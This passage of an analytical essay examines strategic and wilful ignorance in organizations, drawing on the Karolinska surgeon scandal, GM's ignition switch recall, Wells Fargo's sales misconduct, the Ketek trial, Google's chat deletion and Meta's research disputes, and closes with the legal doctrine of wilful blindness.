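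Essén and Alvesson argue that the managers treated some doubtful matters as certain and some answerable questions as unanswerable, a combination they call ambiguity-juggling. It works because people see no reason to investigate a question they consider settled or unanswerable. Essén and Alvesson also considered simpler explanations, including that the managers lacked time or did not understand the problem, but several of their sources contradicted these.

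At first the managers treated the surgeon's ability as certain. The recruitment team was surprised when four of the five former colleagues who gave references called him technically outstanding but raised concerns about his moral compass and appetite for risk. The head of the department then emailed the head of the university that Sweden's first kidney and liver transplants had also needed an unusual person, and that some of those patients had died too. The team sought one more opinion of his character, from a politician in Tuscany who was well known as his admirer. A manager later recalled that they had asked themselves whether the surgeon could be a one-of-a-kind scientist, "yes or no."

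If the answer was yes, the reasoning went, complaints about him were to be expected, because people always complain about geniuses. This shifted attention from his conduct to whether he was a genius.

The managers, in contrast, treated the warnings as too unclear to judge. In 2011 four employees began to report that his patients were having extreme complications. The plastic windpipes were not integrating with the surrounding tissue. In 2013 two of these critics took their concerns to the professor who led the ear, nose and throat unit and to the secretary of the Nobel Assembly, which awards the prize in medicine. The reply was, "This is too advanced for us to understand." Yet the critics were describing what they had seen happen to patients. One of them later remarked that the same institution insisted on quantitative proof of every little detail before introducing a new treatment.

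If the critic described it fairly, that contrast is strong evidence of selective ignorance, because the managers demanded detail in one case and called it meaningless in the other. But the early warnings were deliberately cautious. The critics had said only that the procedures might be immature and too risky, and a manager in 2011 could reasonably have wanted to wait for more evidence.

By 2014 that excuse no longer applied. The internal critics submitted a 400-page report on his research, and a foreign researcher filed a formal complaint that several papers in The Lancet had exaggerated the success of the operations. The complainants asked whether he had experimented on animals before operating on people, and whether he had obtained ethical approval.

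When the managers could no longer rely on his reputation as a genius, they turned to their own responsibilities for certainty. A new head of the university referred the foreign researcher's complaint to the ethics committee, which found the accusations unsubstantiated and classified the issues as philosophy of science, not research ethics. The head accepted this, which left scientists to debate the matter among themselves. Others also matched fragments of the warnings to existing procedures, and nobody assessed the warnings as a whole. Compartmentalization was partly a response to the warnings, because the managers had received a single problem and divided it up.

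In 2015, after an article in the New York Times, the head commissioned an external review, which ran to about 1,500 pages and found Macchiarini guilty of research malpractice. Shortly afterwards the head announced that the university had cleared Macchiarini. The head and his advisers cited a paragraph of the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of medical research ethics, which lets doctors try unproven treatments on consenting patients when no proven one works. Several medical specialists later disputed in court hearings that the paragraph applied, saying the patients' conditions could be seen as chronic or at least partly treatable by other methods.

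In private, managers sometimes admitted that the warnings might have merit. They now described the effects of investigating as unknowable. Karolinska might lose its reputation and donations, or people might lose their careers. The longer managers waited, the more damaging it would be to discover that they had neglected a real danger. An employee said that people made more effort in this period "to know just enough to be able to dismiss the warnings."

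The group that went along with this also grew. Until the end of 2013 it consisted of the managers and their close colleagues. By 2015 much of the organization had heard of the accusations. Colleagues congratulated the critics but said they would not take the matter further themselves. In 2021 an employee wrote in an opinion piece that hundreds of people had known and kept silent.

How much of this was ignorance is debatable. When the head of the university rejected the external review, he already had a finding of malpractice, so his conduct was closer to denial. The earlier managers fit wilful ignorance better, since they could have examined the patients' results and did not. Essén and Alvesson stress that managers sought some knowledge in both periods, and that this helped them avoid the rest. A company may therefore commission an inquiry and still be avoiding the answer, if the inquiry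 covers only a small part of the problem.

The evidence on intent is mixed. Essén and Alvesson do not think the managers had an explicit or coordinated strategy, and one manager admitted having had no idea what the right thing was. But the two researchers also found that the managers shared an unwillingness to look, largely because they wanted to protect a possible breakthrough and the reputations attached to it. Warnings reached five levels of management, so the ignorance is hard to explain as purely structural. It is unclear from the case how much the managers were protecting themselves and how much they were just putting off something unpleasant.

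### Studying an absence

When people don't ask a question, they leave little evidence for a researcher to find. Essén and colleagues had not planned to study ignored data. They expected the Swedish specialists to resent being measured, and were surprised to find everyone content. To show that nobody had used the results, they then had to look for an example in every group and find none. They spoke to specialists in all 21 county councils but to council employees in only seven, so they might have missed a council that had quietly acted on its figures.

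Essén and Alvesson had an easier task in this respect because warnings leave dated records. They could place each warning and the response to it on a timeline, and could refer to the timeline if an interviewee claimed not to have known. But this method works only if someone has given a warning.

A further problem, Van Portfliet and Fanchini argue in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, is that people who are suppressing knowledge are unlikely to discuss it with researchers. If researchers wait until the facts have come out, they are studying an exposed secret or lie instead. The two want to observe the suppression while it is happening.

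They propose following what they call boundary objects, which can be documents or topics of conversation. Researchers would interview or observe people in an organization and note which objects keep coming up. They would then compare what each object means to different people, and check whether someone powerful is enforcing one meaning over the others.

One example is an organization involved in systematic tax evasion, which nobody there could mention openly. Instead, an employee talked at length about high staff turnover and missing files. The organization regarded these as routine problems, but the employee meant that people were resigning to avoid taking part in the fraud and that the director wanted certain documents to disappear. The organization tolerated this talk until other people began to understand it, and then retaliated.

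In their other example, a study participant read a draft of the paper, withdrew consent and threatened to sue if the researcher published the material. In both examples, someone already had the knowledge and someone else wanted to stop it from spreading. The method therefore seems better suited to studying secrecy than to studying a leader who never asked. It also requires access to the organization, which 36 corporations denied Jackall.

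The Swedish case might still help explain why data goes unused. The compilers saw the reports as an achievement, the specialists saw them as a defense against inspection, and the councils saw them as proof that they were monitoring care. No one had to suppress the information in the reports, because none of these purposes required anyone to act on it.

### From hospitals to companies

Much of this evidence comes from outside corporations. Heimer studied clinics, and the Swedish research concerns public health care and a university hospital. Jackall thought managers had a lot in common with other white-collar workers, and in *Moral mazes* he named those in academia, medicine, science and politics. If he was right, we should be able to learn something about companies from hospital findings, though some will apply better than others.

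Essén and Alvesson expect ambiguity-juggling to be especially relevant in fairly open settings such as public services, where managers more often have to justify their decisions publicly. A private company can decline to comment, so its managers might avoid the same knowledge with fewer arguments and leave fewer documents behind. Essén and Alvesson also expect the practice where star employees, charismatic leaders, ambitious innovation projects or conformist cultures lead people to neglect alarms. Many companies have at least one of these.

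The Swedish comparisons involved several independent organizations, none of them in charge of the others. A chief executive, by contrast, can order a department to explain a figure. "It's not my job" is therefore a weaker excuse at the top of a company than it was for anyone in that system, although it may work just as well for the staff below.

Jackall's findings come from steep hierarchies in the 1980s. In the 2006 interview he said he had not done extensive fieldwork in newly decentralized firms, but suspected from conversations that personal ties might matter even more there. He described one supposedly self-governing organization of professionals whose chief executive was always appointing committees. The committees worked hard on their reports, and the chief executive praised them and moved on to the next crisis. The reports accumulated over the years, and most of the recommendations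 were quietly dropped.

None of these studies can show how common such behavior is. Essén and Alvesson chose Karolinska because it was an extreme case, and Jackall worked mainly in three firms. When managers investigate a warning promptly, there is usually no scandal for researchers to study. So nobody knows what share of warnings managers ignore, or how many of the ignored warnings were false alarms.

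Senior managers' intentions are even harder to establish. The managers at Karolinska were speaking years after the events, some of them in court, where they had a strong reason to appear innocent. The emails from the time are better evidence because their writers did not know how events would turn out. Outsiders seldom see a private company's emails unless a lawsuit or an official investigation reveals them.

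## Investigations after corporate failures: divided files and uncombined data

After a disaster, investigators can often get access that companies refuse to academic researchers. They copy executives' hard drives, search millions of documents and question staff one by one. Their reports are among the best evidence of what people inside a private company knew and when, although the company often pays for them. Three cases have unusually full records: a car part at General Motors (GM), dismissals at the bank Wells Fargo, and a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek.

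### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 GM began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because their ignition switches turned too easily. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, mostly from the 2003 to 2007 model years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. A heavy key ring or a rough road could move the switch from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. Early counts linked at least 13 deaths to the switch. Jennings and Trautman note in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* that the number had passed 100 by the summer of 2015.

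GM hired a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. He told a Senate subcommittee that his law firm had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

He traced the defect to one engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, who in 2002 approved a switch far below GM's specification. DeGiorgio had struggled with the part and signed an email to the supplier "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio," according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The colleagues who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn until 2013 that he had approved a substandard part.

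Drivers of the Saturn Ion, the first car with the switch, almost immediately complained of stalling, and Cobalt drivers did the same from 2004. GM's engineers classed the stalls as a problem of "customer convenience" because they reasoned that a driver could still, with effort, steer a stalled car to the side of the road. GM had designed the cars so that the airbags stopped working when the key moved to Accessory, so the information existed in the company, but the engineers judging the switch did not have it.

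The classification mattered because GM had different rules for safety and for convenience. Employees consistently told Valukas that cost should not be a factor once they had identified a safety problem. But a fix for an annoyance had to be worth its price, and in the 2000s GM was cutting costs severely. Several committees debated whether possible fixes were cost-effective. GM could therefore leave the switch unfixed without anyone deciding to accept a risk to life.

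One of these committees should have been able to make the connection but missed it. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, in which GM brought together engineers from across the vehicle so that they could recognize when a problem affected other functions. On March 1, 2005, the committee received a presentation with two "Best Solutions," neither of which involved improving the switch.

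Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not determine who had made the decisions (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). He also described a "cabining of responsibility," in which employees assumed that the problem belonged to somebody else (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). GM's budget rules encouraged this. If the team responsible for one car wanted a change that affected other models, it had to pay for those models too, according to *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a review by the safety consultancy Aerossurance that quotes the Valukas report at length.

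In 2006 DeGiorgio authorized a stronger switch but did not change the part number, which misled later investigators. They compared crash data and saw a marked difference between cars built before and after the 2008 model year, but their records listed the same switch for all of them. When they asked DeGiorgio, he told them he had never changed it. He has since maintained that he does not remember ordering the change. In this case GM's staff had put the right data together, but they could not interpret the result because the record was false.

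In 2007 GM personnel began to notice that airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalt crashes, and people outside the company connected the failures to the ignition switch. GM assigned the problem to an engineer with no deadline and no instructions about what to produce. By 2011 GM personnel knew that there was a pattern and that the switch might be the cause, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that it could face punitive damages for waiting so long. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the answer by taking apart an old switch and a newer one and comparing them. GM took another ten months to order a recall.

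### What GM's leaders heard

Valukas concluded that top executives, including Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, had known few details about the switch. In December 2013 the executives who decided on recalls met to consider the Cobalt. Their staff gave them no information about deaths, and they put off the decision for about six weeks.

The board of directors usually received safety data as totals, which rarely included specific concerns and could obscure one dangerous part among hundreds of harmless ones. No single board committee was responsible for all vehicle safety.

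GM's lawyers were better placed than anyone to see the pattern, because claims from separate crashes all came to them. According to a review by the Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, Valukas criticized the lawyers for failing to identify trends and for not taking important safety issues to more senior attorneys. GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, did not know about the Cobalt lawsuits until January 2014, although lawyers below him had approved a $5 million settlement with one victim, according to a summary by the World Socialist Web Site (2014). A lawyer who settles claims one at a time has no particular reason to count them, but one would expect a general counsel to want to know about a settlement of that size and a warning about punitive damages.

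### Missing notes and words to avoid

Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Investigators found no such order, and Valukas treated the belief as a kind of urban myth. For many meetings, he found no clear record of who attended or what they discussed or decided.

GM employees were also careful about words, even before 2008, when GM trained some of them on words and phrases to avoid in writing. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that a draft of a December 2005 service bulletin stated that the cars could "stall," but GM left the word out of the version it sent to dealers and the federal regulator. GM had used the same word in a preliminary notice to dealers ten months earlier, so the people who dropped it in December knew the cars could stall and were managing how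 the problem would look to outsiders.

GM had learned how expensive a written analysis could be. Jennings and Trautman recount that in 1973 a junior engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated what deaths in fuel-tank fires cost the company. He valued a life at $200,000, assumed 500 deaths a year and arrived at $2.40 per car. An in-house lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that Ivey's documents were among the "potentially most harmful and most damaging" that GM could ever have to produce. In 1999 the memo and the lawyer's comment helped to persuade a Los Angeles jury to award six people $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later reduced. The case helps to explain how a whole workforce could come to believe that taking notes was against the rules when nobody had issued such a rule, though nobody has shown that engineers at the Cobalt meetings had the case in mind.

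The missing notes also weaken Valukas's finding of no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, because the company's staff had avoided creating such evidence at the meetings where it was most likely to arise.

### Incompetence or cover-up at GM

GM announced the results of the investigation in *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014), emphasizing that Valukas had found no conspiracy or cover-up. Fifteen employees had left the company, and GM had disciplined five more. The company also told Congress that no single person had been involved in all the events.

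Many outsiders rejected this account. At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette complained that Valukas had not identified one senior leader as responsible. Barra had been in charge of global product development from 2011, and vehicle safety staff had reported to her directly or through others. DeGette found it alarming that senior executives had not known about something so deadly and did not accept this as an excuse, though she did not claim that Barra had known of the defect.

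The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges." It accused him of leaving out documents in which GM's top management treated stalling as a safety defect. The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims about the recalled cars that GM had reported to the regulator. If so, GM had combined at least some of the relevant records because the law required it to, and had then sent them to the government without acting on them. The ABA Journal reported that lawyers for the family whose expert had found the changed switch also alleged a cover-up, but they were suing GM and had an interest in that conclusion.

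The authorities penalized GM mainly for not disclosing the defect. In May 2014 GM agreed to pay the regulator $35 million for missing the legal deadline of five working days to report it. In September 2015 prosecutors announced criminal charges and an agreement to defer prosecution, under which GM forfeited $900 million. In a later trial deposition, Barra said that engineers had misdiagnosed the defect in 2004 and 2005, and that GM had failed to disclose it to the regulator from about the spring of 2012 until February 2014.

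Those dates suggest that no single explanation covers the whole period. The mistake of 2004 and 2005 looks mostly structural, since nobody gained from misunderstanding the airbags and the people judging the switch were not the ones who knew how the airbags worked. From 2007 the engineers had repeated warnings and a visible pattern but showed no urgency, which fits avoidance better. By 2012, on Barra's own account, GM was withholding a defect from its regulator, which is secrecy rather than ignorance. The clearest sign of one person hiding something is that DeGiorgio left the part number unchanged, and he may have been protecting only himself. There is little evidence that GM's top executives arranged to stay uninformed.

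### Dismissals at Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, the missing fact was the total number of employees dismissed for sales misconduct. The bank's retail division, the Community Bank, gave branch employees aggressive sales goals. Some employees met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, then moving customers' money between accounts to make the new ones look active. A 2016 federal order identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that might have been unauthorized and funded in this way. The bank dismissed people for such misconduct each year, and the total would have shown how widespread the practices were.

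Wells Fargo's independent directors hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling to investigate the bank's sales practices. The firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The directors put much of the blame on the bank's decentralized structure. Managers often told division heads to "run it like you own it," and the divisions had their own risk and human resources staff. The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and only secondarily to the risk managers at headquarters.

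Departments at headquarters worked through cases one by one. Human resources handled some part of almost every case and had a great deal of information in its systems but had not developed a way to consolidate it. The legal department advised on individual lawsuits and did not fully consider whether they formed a pattern. The auditors checked controls, mostly found them effective, and did not think looking for the cause of the misconduct was part of their role.

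The bank had been able to count cases of sales misconduct for years, although all this looks like structural ignorance. In 2004 a member of its internal investigations group wrote a memo on employees who manipulated sales figures. The cases had increased from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to a projected 223. Consultants later used a database the group kept to reconstruct the trend, and found 61 dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007 and 447 in the last quarter of 2013.

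The Community Bank measured unwanted accounts by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. This share fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. Managers called accounts that customers canceled or never used "slippage," and regarded some slippage as an unavoidable part of doing business.

The total also reached headquarters. The bank's chief operational risk officer knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year before she left around the end of 2013, and she considered the number low and stable. In November 2013, after the Los Angeles Times exposed improper sales practices in the city, the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked for the figures and learned that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1 percent of its employees a year for sales violations.

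Stumpf took the 1 percent figure as good news because it seemed to mean that 99 percent of employees were doing their jobs correctly. Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the sales goals, found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. The directors pointed out that the 1 percent included only people whom the bank had caught. It also covered only one year, and a bank that dismisses 1,000 people annually for the same offense has dismissed 5,000 after five years. Stumpf apparently did not follow up on the figure in 2013 or 2014, and in May 2015 he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic."

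The chief executive had the combined figure for almost three years and found it reassuring. Unlike the staff in the Swedish health care study, he could not say that responding was somebody else's job, because he could have ordered an inquiry the day he saw the figure.

### What the Wells Fargo board received

The directors had a harder time getting figures. The table follows their own account.

| Date | Recipient | Information received |
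|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Board and its Risk Committee | Management listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" |
| May 2015 | Risk Committee | 230 dismissals, although the committee had asked for the total across the Community Bank |
| October 2015 | Full board | A presentation by Tolstedt that many directors thought understated the problem |
| May 2016 | Audit and Examination Committee | 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
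| July 2016 | Audit and Examination Committee | 483 dismissals in the first five months of 2016 |
| September 2016 | Full board | About 5,300 dismissals from January 2011 to March 2016 |

The May 2015 entry is the strongest evidence of intent. The committee had expressly requested a total and the bank's investigators had the data, but after Russ Anderson challenged those data, the total did not appear in the report. Earlier, when risk staff at headquarters wanted a presentation describing the current state of sales practices, she wrote in an email that she would rather do that "verbally because this deck is subject to the regulators review." Here a senior officer stated her reason herself, whereas GM's employees had only a rumor about what their lawyers wanted.

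After a regional manager, Lisa Stevens, told the bank's chief risk officer about unrealistic sales goals in September 2012, Tolstedt ordered her to stop talking to him. He later invited the Community Bank's head of human resources to discuss staff turnover with a risk committee, but postponed the session when Tolstedt objected. Tolstedt's actions suggest that her superiors' ignorance was an asset to her as head of a division. Plausible deniability usually protects the superiors instead.

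The directors thought Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably wanted to handle the problem on their own terms and did not mean to encourage misconduct. Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyer's advice. Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, and in 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination by failing to disclose the dismissal figures to the regulator.

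The board's claim of ignorance deserves some skepticism. The directors wrote that they first learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements with regulators in September 2016. That may be true of the five-year total, but four months earlier one of the board's committees had received figures for 2014 and 2015 totaling 2,287. The directors also had a personal interest in the findings. The California State Assembly noted in a briefing that the four who supervised the investigation included Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the Risk Committee. Another of the four was Stephen Sanger, a director since 2003.

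Eleanor Bloxham (2017), a commentator on corporate governance, wrote in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the board had failed in all its aims, including finding the root causes. A shareholder advisory firm recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

The directors admitted that they should have centralized the bank's risk staff sooner, insisted on more detailed plans from management, and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. These are oversight errors by people who trusted what they were told. A less friendly investigator might have asked why the Risk Committee waited a year after May 2015 for a number it had already requested.

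### The Ketek trial

Leaders at GM and Wells Fargo could at least claim that the facts had not reached them. In the case of the antibiotic Ketek, made by the company that became Sanofi-Aventis, both the manufacturer and the regulator had received reports of problems, and the dispute was over what they had learned from those reports.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) feared Ketek might damage the liver and asked for more safety data. The company responded with Study 3014, enrolling 24,000 patients in five months and paying doctors $400 for each one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*. It reported that Ketek was as safe as the alternatives. But the doctor who had enrolled the most patients had invented some of them and submitted fraudulent data on others. She later went to prison for nearly five years.

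The company acknowledged that it had known of problems at her clinic, but said it had tried to correct them and denied any wrongdoing. In a 2007 warning letter, the FDA accused the company of knowingly submitting data from investigators who had committed serious violations (Barnes, 2007, *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud*). Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, told Congress that the study had so many "red flags" that the company should have notified the agency (MM+M, 2008).

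The letter alleged that the company knew the data were bad, while Loveland's point was that it had enough information to find out. The company drew a similar distinction in its defense, admitting that it had seen problems at a clinic but not that it had seen fraud. Large trials always have some problems, so a company can know about them without knowing about a crime. The defense is weaker for the clinic that enrolled the most patients, because a company would normally check that one most carefully.

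In January 2003, the FDA asked outside experts for advice on Ketek without telling them about the trouble with the study. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes a March 25, 2004 memo in which the FDA's own scientific investigators wrote that the study involved "multiple instances of fraud" and that nobody could be confident in the data from any site. The FDA approved the drug about a week later. In a May 2006 letter, the Senate Finance Committee (2006) passed on an allegation that the agency had approved Ketek with full knowledge of the problems, and asked why the FDA's website still cited a fraudulent trial. The head of the FDA testified that the agency had not used the study to approve the drug.

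McGoey developed her argument about strategic ignorance from this case. A regulator that was uncertain about the risk to the liver has less to answer for than one that knew of it. The uncertainty was partly real, because a fraudulent trial cannot show whether a drug is safe. The fraud therefore also gave everybody an honest reason to say they did not know.

Divided work explains some of this, particularly the ignorance of the FDA's outside experts, who depended on the agency for information. It does not explain why the FDA kept citing the study for two years after its own investigators had condemned it. As for the manufacturer, the evidence favors at least wilful ignorance if Loveland's account is right, and outright concealment if the FDA's is. But the FDA had its own reputation to defend when it wrote the warning letter, which is an accusation, not a court's verdict.

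### Who writes these reports, and when

Outsiders can check only part of what a company's investigator reports. A federal judge ruled that GM did not have to give crash victims' lawyers the notes from Valukas's interviews, Courthouse News reported. His firm had told employees the interviews were confidential and would help GM request legal advice. The public can read his conclusions and the documents he cited but can't compare them with what the witnesses said. Valukas also had no access to employees of the parts supplier Delphi and only limited access to its records, according to WBOI (2014).

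Investigations that a company pays for still reveal much that embarrasses it. GM had no reason to want the missing notes or the unchanged part number made public, so those findings are fairly safe to believe. There is more reason to doubt the findings that clear the people who commissioned or supervised the work, and in both reports those findings concern what leaders knew.

Defects that engineers catch in time don't lead to 325-page reports like the one on GM's Cobalt. GM typically carried out about 30 recalls a year, and many of them must have gone through the same committees, with the same lack of notes. Without studying those recalls, an investigator can't tell whether these habits caused the Cobalt disaster or are just common in large companies. The same problem applies to Wells Fargo's decentralization, which its managers had credited with helping the bank through the 2008 financial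 crisis.

Hindsight also makes a stall and a failed airbag look like obvious parts of one defect, but in 2005 they were separate items in a great mass of complaints. *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2014) describes how the federal regulator also failed to identify the defect from the information it had. The regulator had no cars to sell, so its failure suggests that the link was hard to see and that GM's engineers were not simply ignoring it.

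This defense has a limit, because a Wisconsin State Patrol report and an Indiana University study both identified the problem years before GM did, without GM's engineers or databases.

Hindsight distorts our judgment of requests with a recorded date much less. The Wells Fargo committee asked for a total in May 2015 and received the figure 230. Anyone comparing the answer with the question could see that they did not match, without knowing how the scandal would end.

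## Court records and legal rules: unwritten practice and the duty to know

People who sue a company can get documents that it would never show a researcher. In American civil cases, each side must hand over its relevant records in a process called discovery, and a judge can punish a party that destroys them. In three recent lawsuits against Google, judges examined how its employees avoided leaving records. Unwritten practice rarely gets that much scrutiny because it usually leaves nothing to examine.

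### Google's chats

Google's employees talk on the company's own chat program, where every conversation has a history setting. In a 2023 request for sanctions, the Justice Department explained that Google kept chats for between 30 days and 18 months if history was on, and permanently deleted them after 24 hours if it was off. History was off by default for many chats, including all those between two people, so these were deleted unless an employee turned it on. The default dates back to at least 2008, when Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, wrote a message about it that the Justice Department quotes in its *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*.

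Deleting messages is usually legal, but once a company can foresee a lawsuit, it must keep anything that may be relevant. Its lawyers normally send the employees concerned a "hold notice" with this instruction. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store in August 2020. Google sent hold notices but let each recipient decide which chats to save, and it kept deleting the rest.

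Judge James Donato ruled on this in March 2023. *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, an online compilation of court papers, quotes his findings. Donato found that Google could have turned chat history on for everyone under a hold notice but chose not to, and that it never checked whether they were saving their chats. Google had claimed that it could not change the setting for individual employees, which Donato called "not truthful." He concluded that the company "intended to subvert the discovery process."

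In some of the surviving chats, employees asked each other to turn history off. "History is a liability," one wrote. Another, Margaret Lam, did not want a "trail of us talking about waivers, etc." When one employee pointed out that a conversation was under a hold notice, a colleague offered to remove that person from it.

Lam also wrote that she did not have a particular document because Google's competition lawyers "might not want us to have a doc like that." She added a smiley, and one joke is weak evidence. But she was describing not writing a document, which differs from deleting one because no court can order a company to preserve a document that nobody wrote. Like the GM employees who took no notes at safety meetings, she was guessing at what the lawyers wanted.

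Google also trained its employees to "communicate with care," and some copied lawyers on their emails. In American law, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential requests for legal advice out of evidence, but copying a lawyer on a message does not by itself make it privileged. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that he had sometimes marked emails as privileged only to indicate that they were confidential. Emily Garber, one of the company's own lawyers, called adding a lawyer in the hope of protection "fake privilege," and Donato called the practice a "frankly astonishing abuse."

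Google answered that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs had a massive collection of contracts, emails and presentations. It added that most of the conduct they complained of predated the lawsuit, when it was free to delete chats. That last argument doesn't excuse what Google deleted after August 2020, but it shows how much discussion a company can lawfully discard before anyone expects a lawsuit.

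Walker was the main witness at a later hearing, held after the court had found that Google lost evidence on purpose. Yet Donato wrote that Walker "showed little awareness of the problems and had not investigated them in any way." This is the closest the Epic record comes to wilful ignorance by a senior leader, because Walker, as chief legal officer, could have ordered an inquiry at any time.

Donato decided that Google should pay the plaintiffs' legal costs in the dispute over the chats. He also told the jurors that they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, though he thought the evidence would have justified requiring that inference. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

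Two other federal judges criticized the same practices but imposed no sanctions. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized internet search. Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* quotes him as saying that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence." The government had asked him to presume that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google and that its business justifications were pretexts. Mehta said he could decide the case without ruling on the evidence handling.

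In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had monopolized parts of the online advertising market. She wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on destroying evidence "may well be sanctionable," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). She too declined to impose sanctions, which were unnecessary because the government had won on the evidence it had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. Google denies mishandling evidence, and in 2023 it changed its policy to preserve more chats.

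On this reasoning, a company that loses anyway faces little added penalty for destroying evidence. If the surviving evidence had been weaker, a penalty would have mattered more, but the government would also have had more trouble showing what was missing. The criticism may still hurt Google in later cases. Other plaintiffs now cite the three judges together, as *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* shows, and MLex's *Advertisers ask US judge to place adverse inference on Google* (2025) reports that advertisers in New York have asked for the kind of inference Donato allowed.

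Most of this is secrecy in the sense used so far, because the people in the chats knew what they were saying and kept it from regulators and opponents. But a company that deletes its conversations after a day also loses part of its own record of why it made decisions. A manager who takes over a contract two years later can't look up why her predecessors wanted it, and she can truthfully say so in court.

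### Meta's research

The allegations against Meta are closer to organizational ignorance because they concern what the company allowed its own researchers to find out. In September 2025 two former employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee about Meta's virtual-reality products. They said the company's lawyers had screened and altered research on children's safety and blocked some of it. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had made sexual approaches to his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a superior then ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes of the claim.

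Meta called this a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual-reality division on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. The number is good evidence that Meta did not avoid the whole subject, but it is little help in judging whether lawyers steered individual studies away from particular questions. An organization can look into some matters while avoiding others, as the managers at Karolinska did.

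In November 2025 school districts suing Meta alleged in a court filing that the company had ended a 2020 study, Project Mercury, and kept the result to itself. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. If the school districts are right, Meta hid a result it already had, as the tobacco companies did. Sattizahn and Savage allege instead that lawyers kept Meta from getting some answers in the first place, which would be strategic ignorance.

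In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime or fraud, and she thought the District had shown enough for that exception to apply. Her pretrial ruling concerned only evidence and did not settle whether Meta had done anything unlawful. Meta replied that these were routine conversations with lawyers and that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings.

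In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable in lawsuits over harm to young users. The verdicts concerned the company's products and its conduct toward the public, and did not settle whether its lawyers meant to keep information from its leaders.

### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it, so someone who avoids learning of a crime can still be punished for it. The Supreme Court made clear in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the doctrine covers much less than wilful ignorance does.

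The case began when Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, wanted to make a deep fryer for an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It chose a model sold in Hong Kong, which carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no infringement, but SEB did have an American patent, and it sued.

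The Court set two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements. Its president knew the American market and the patent system well, and the Court could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability."

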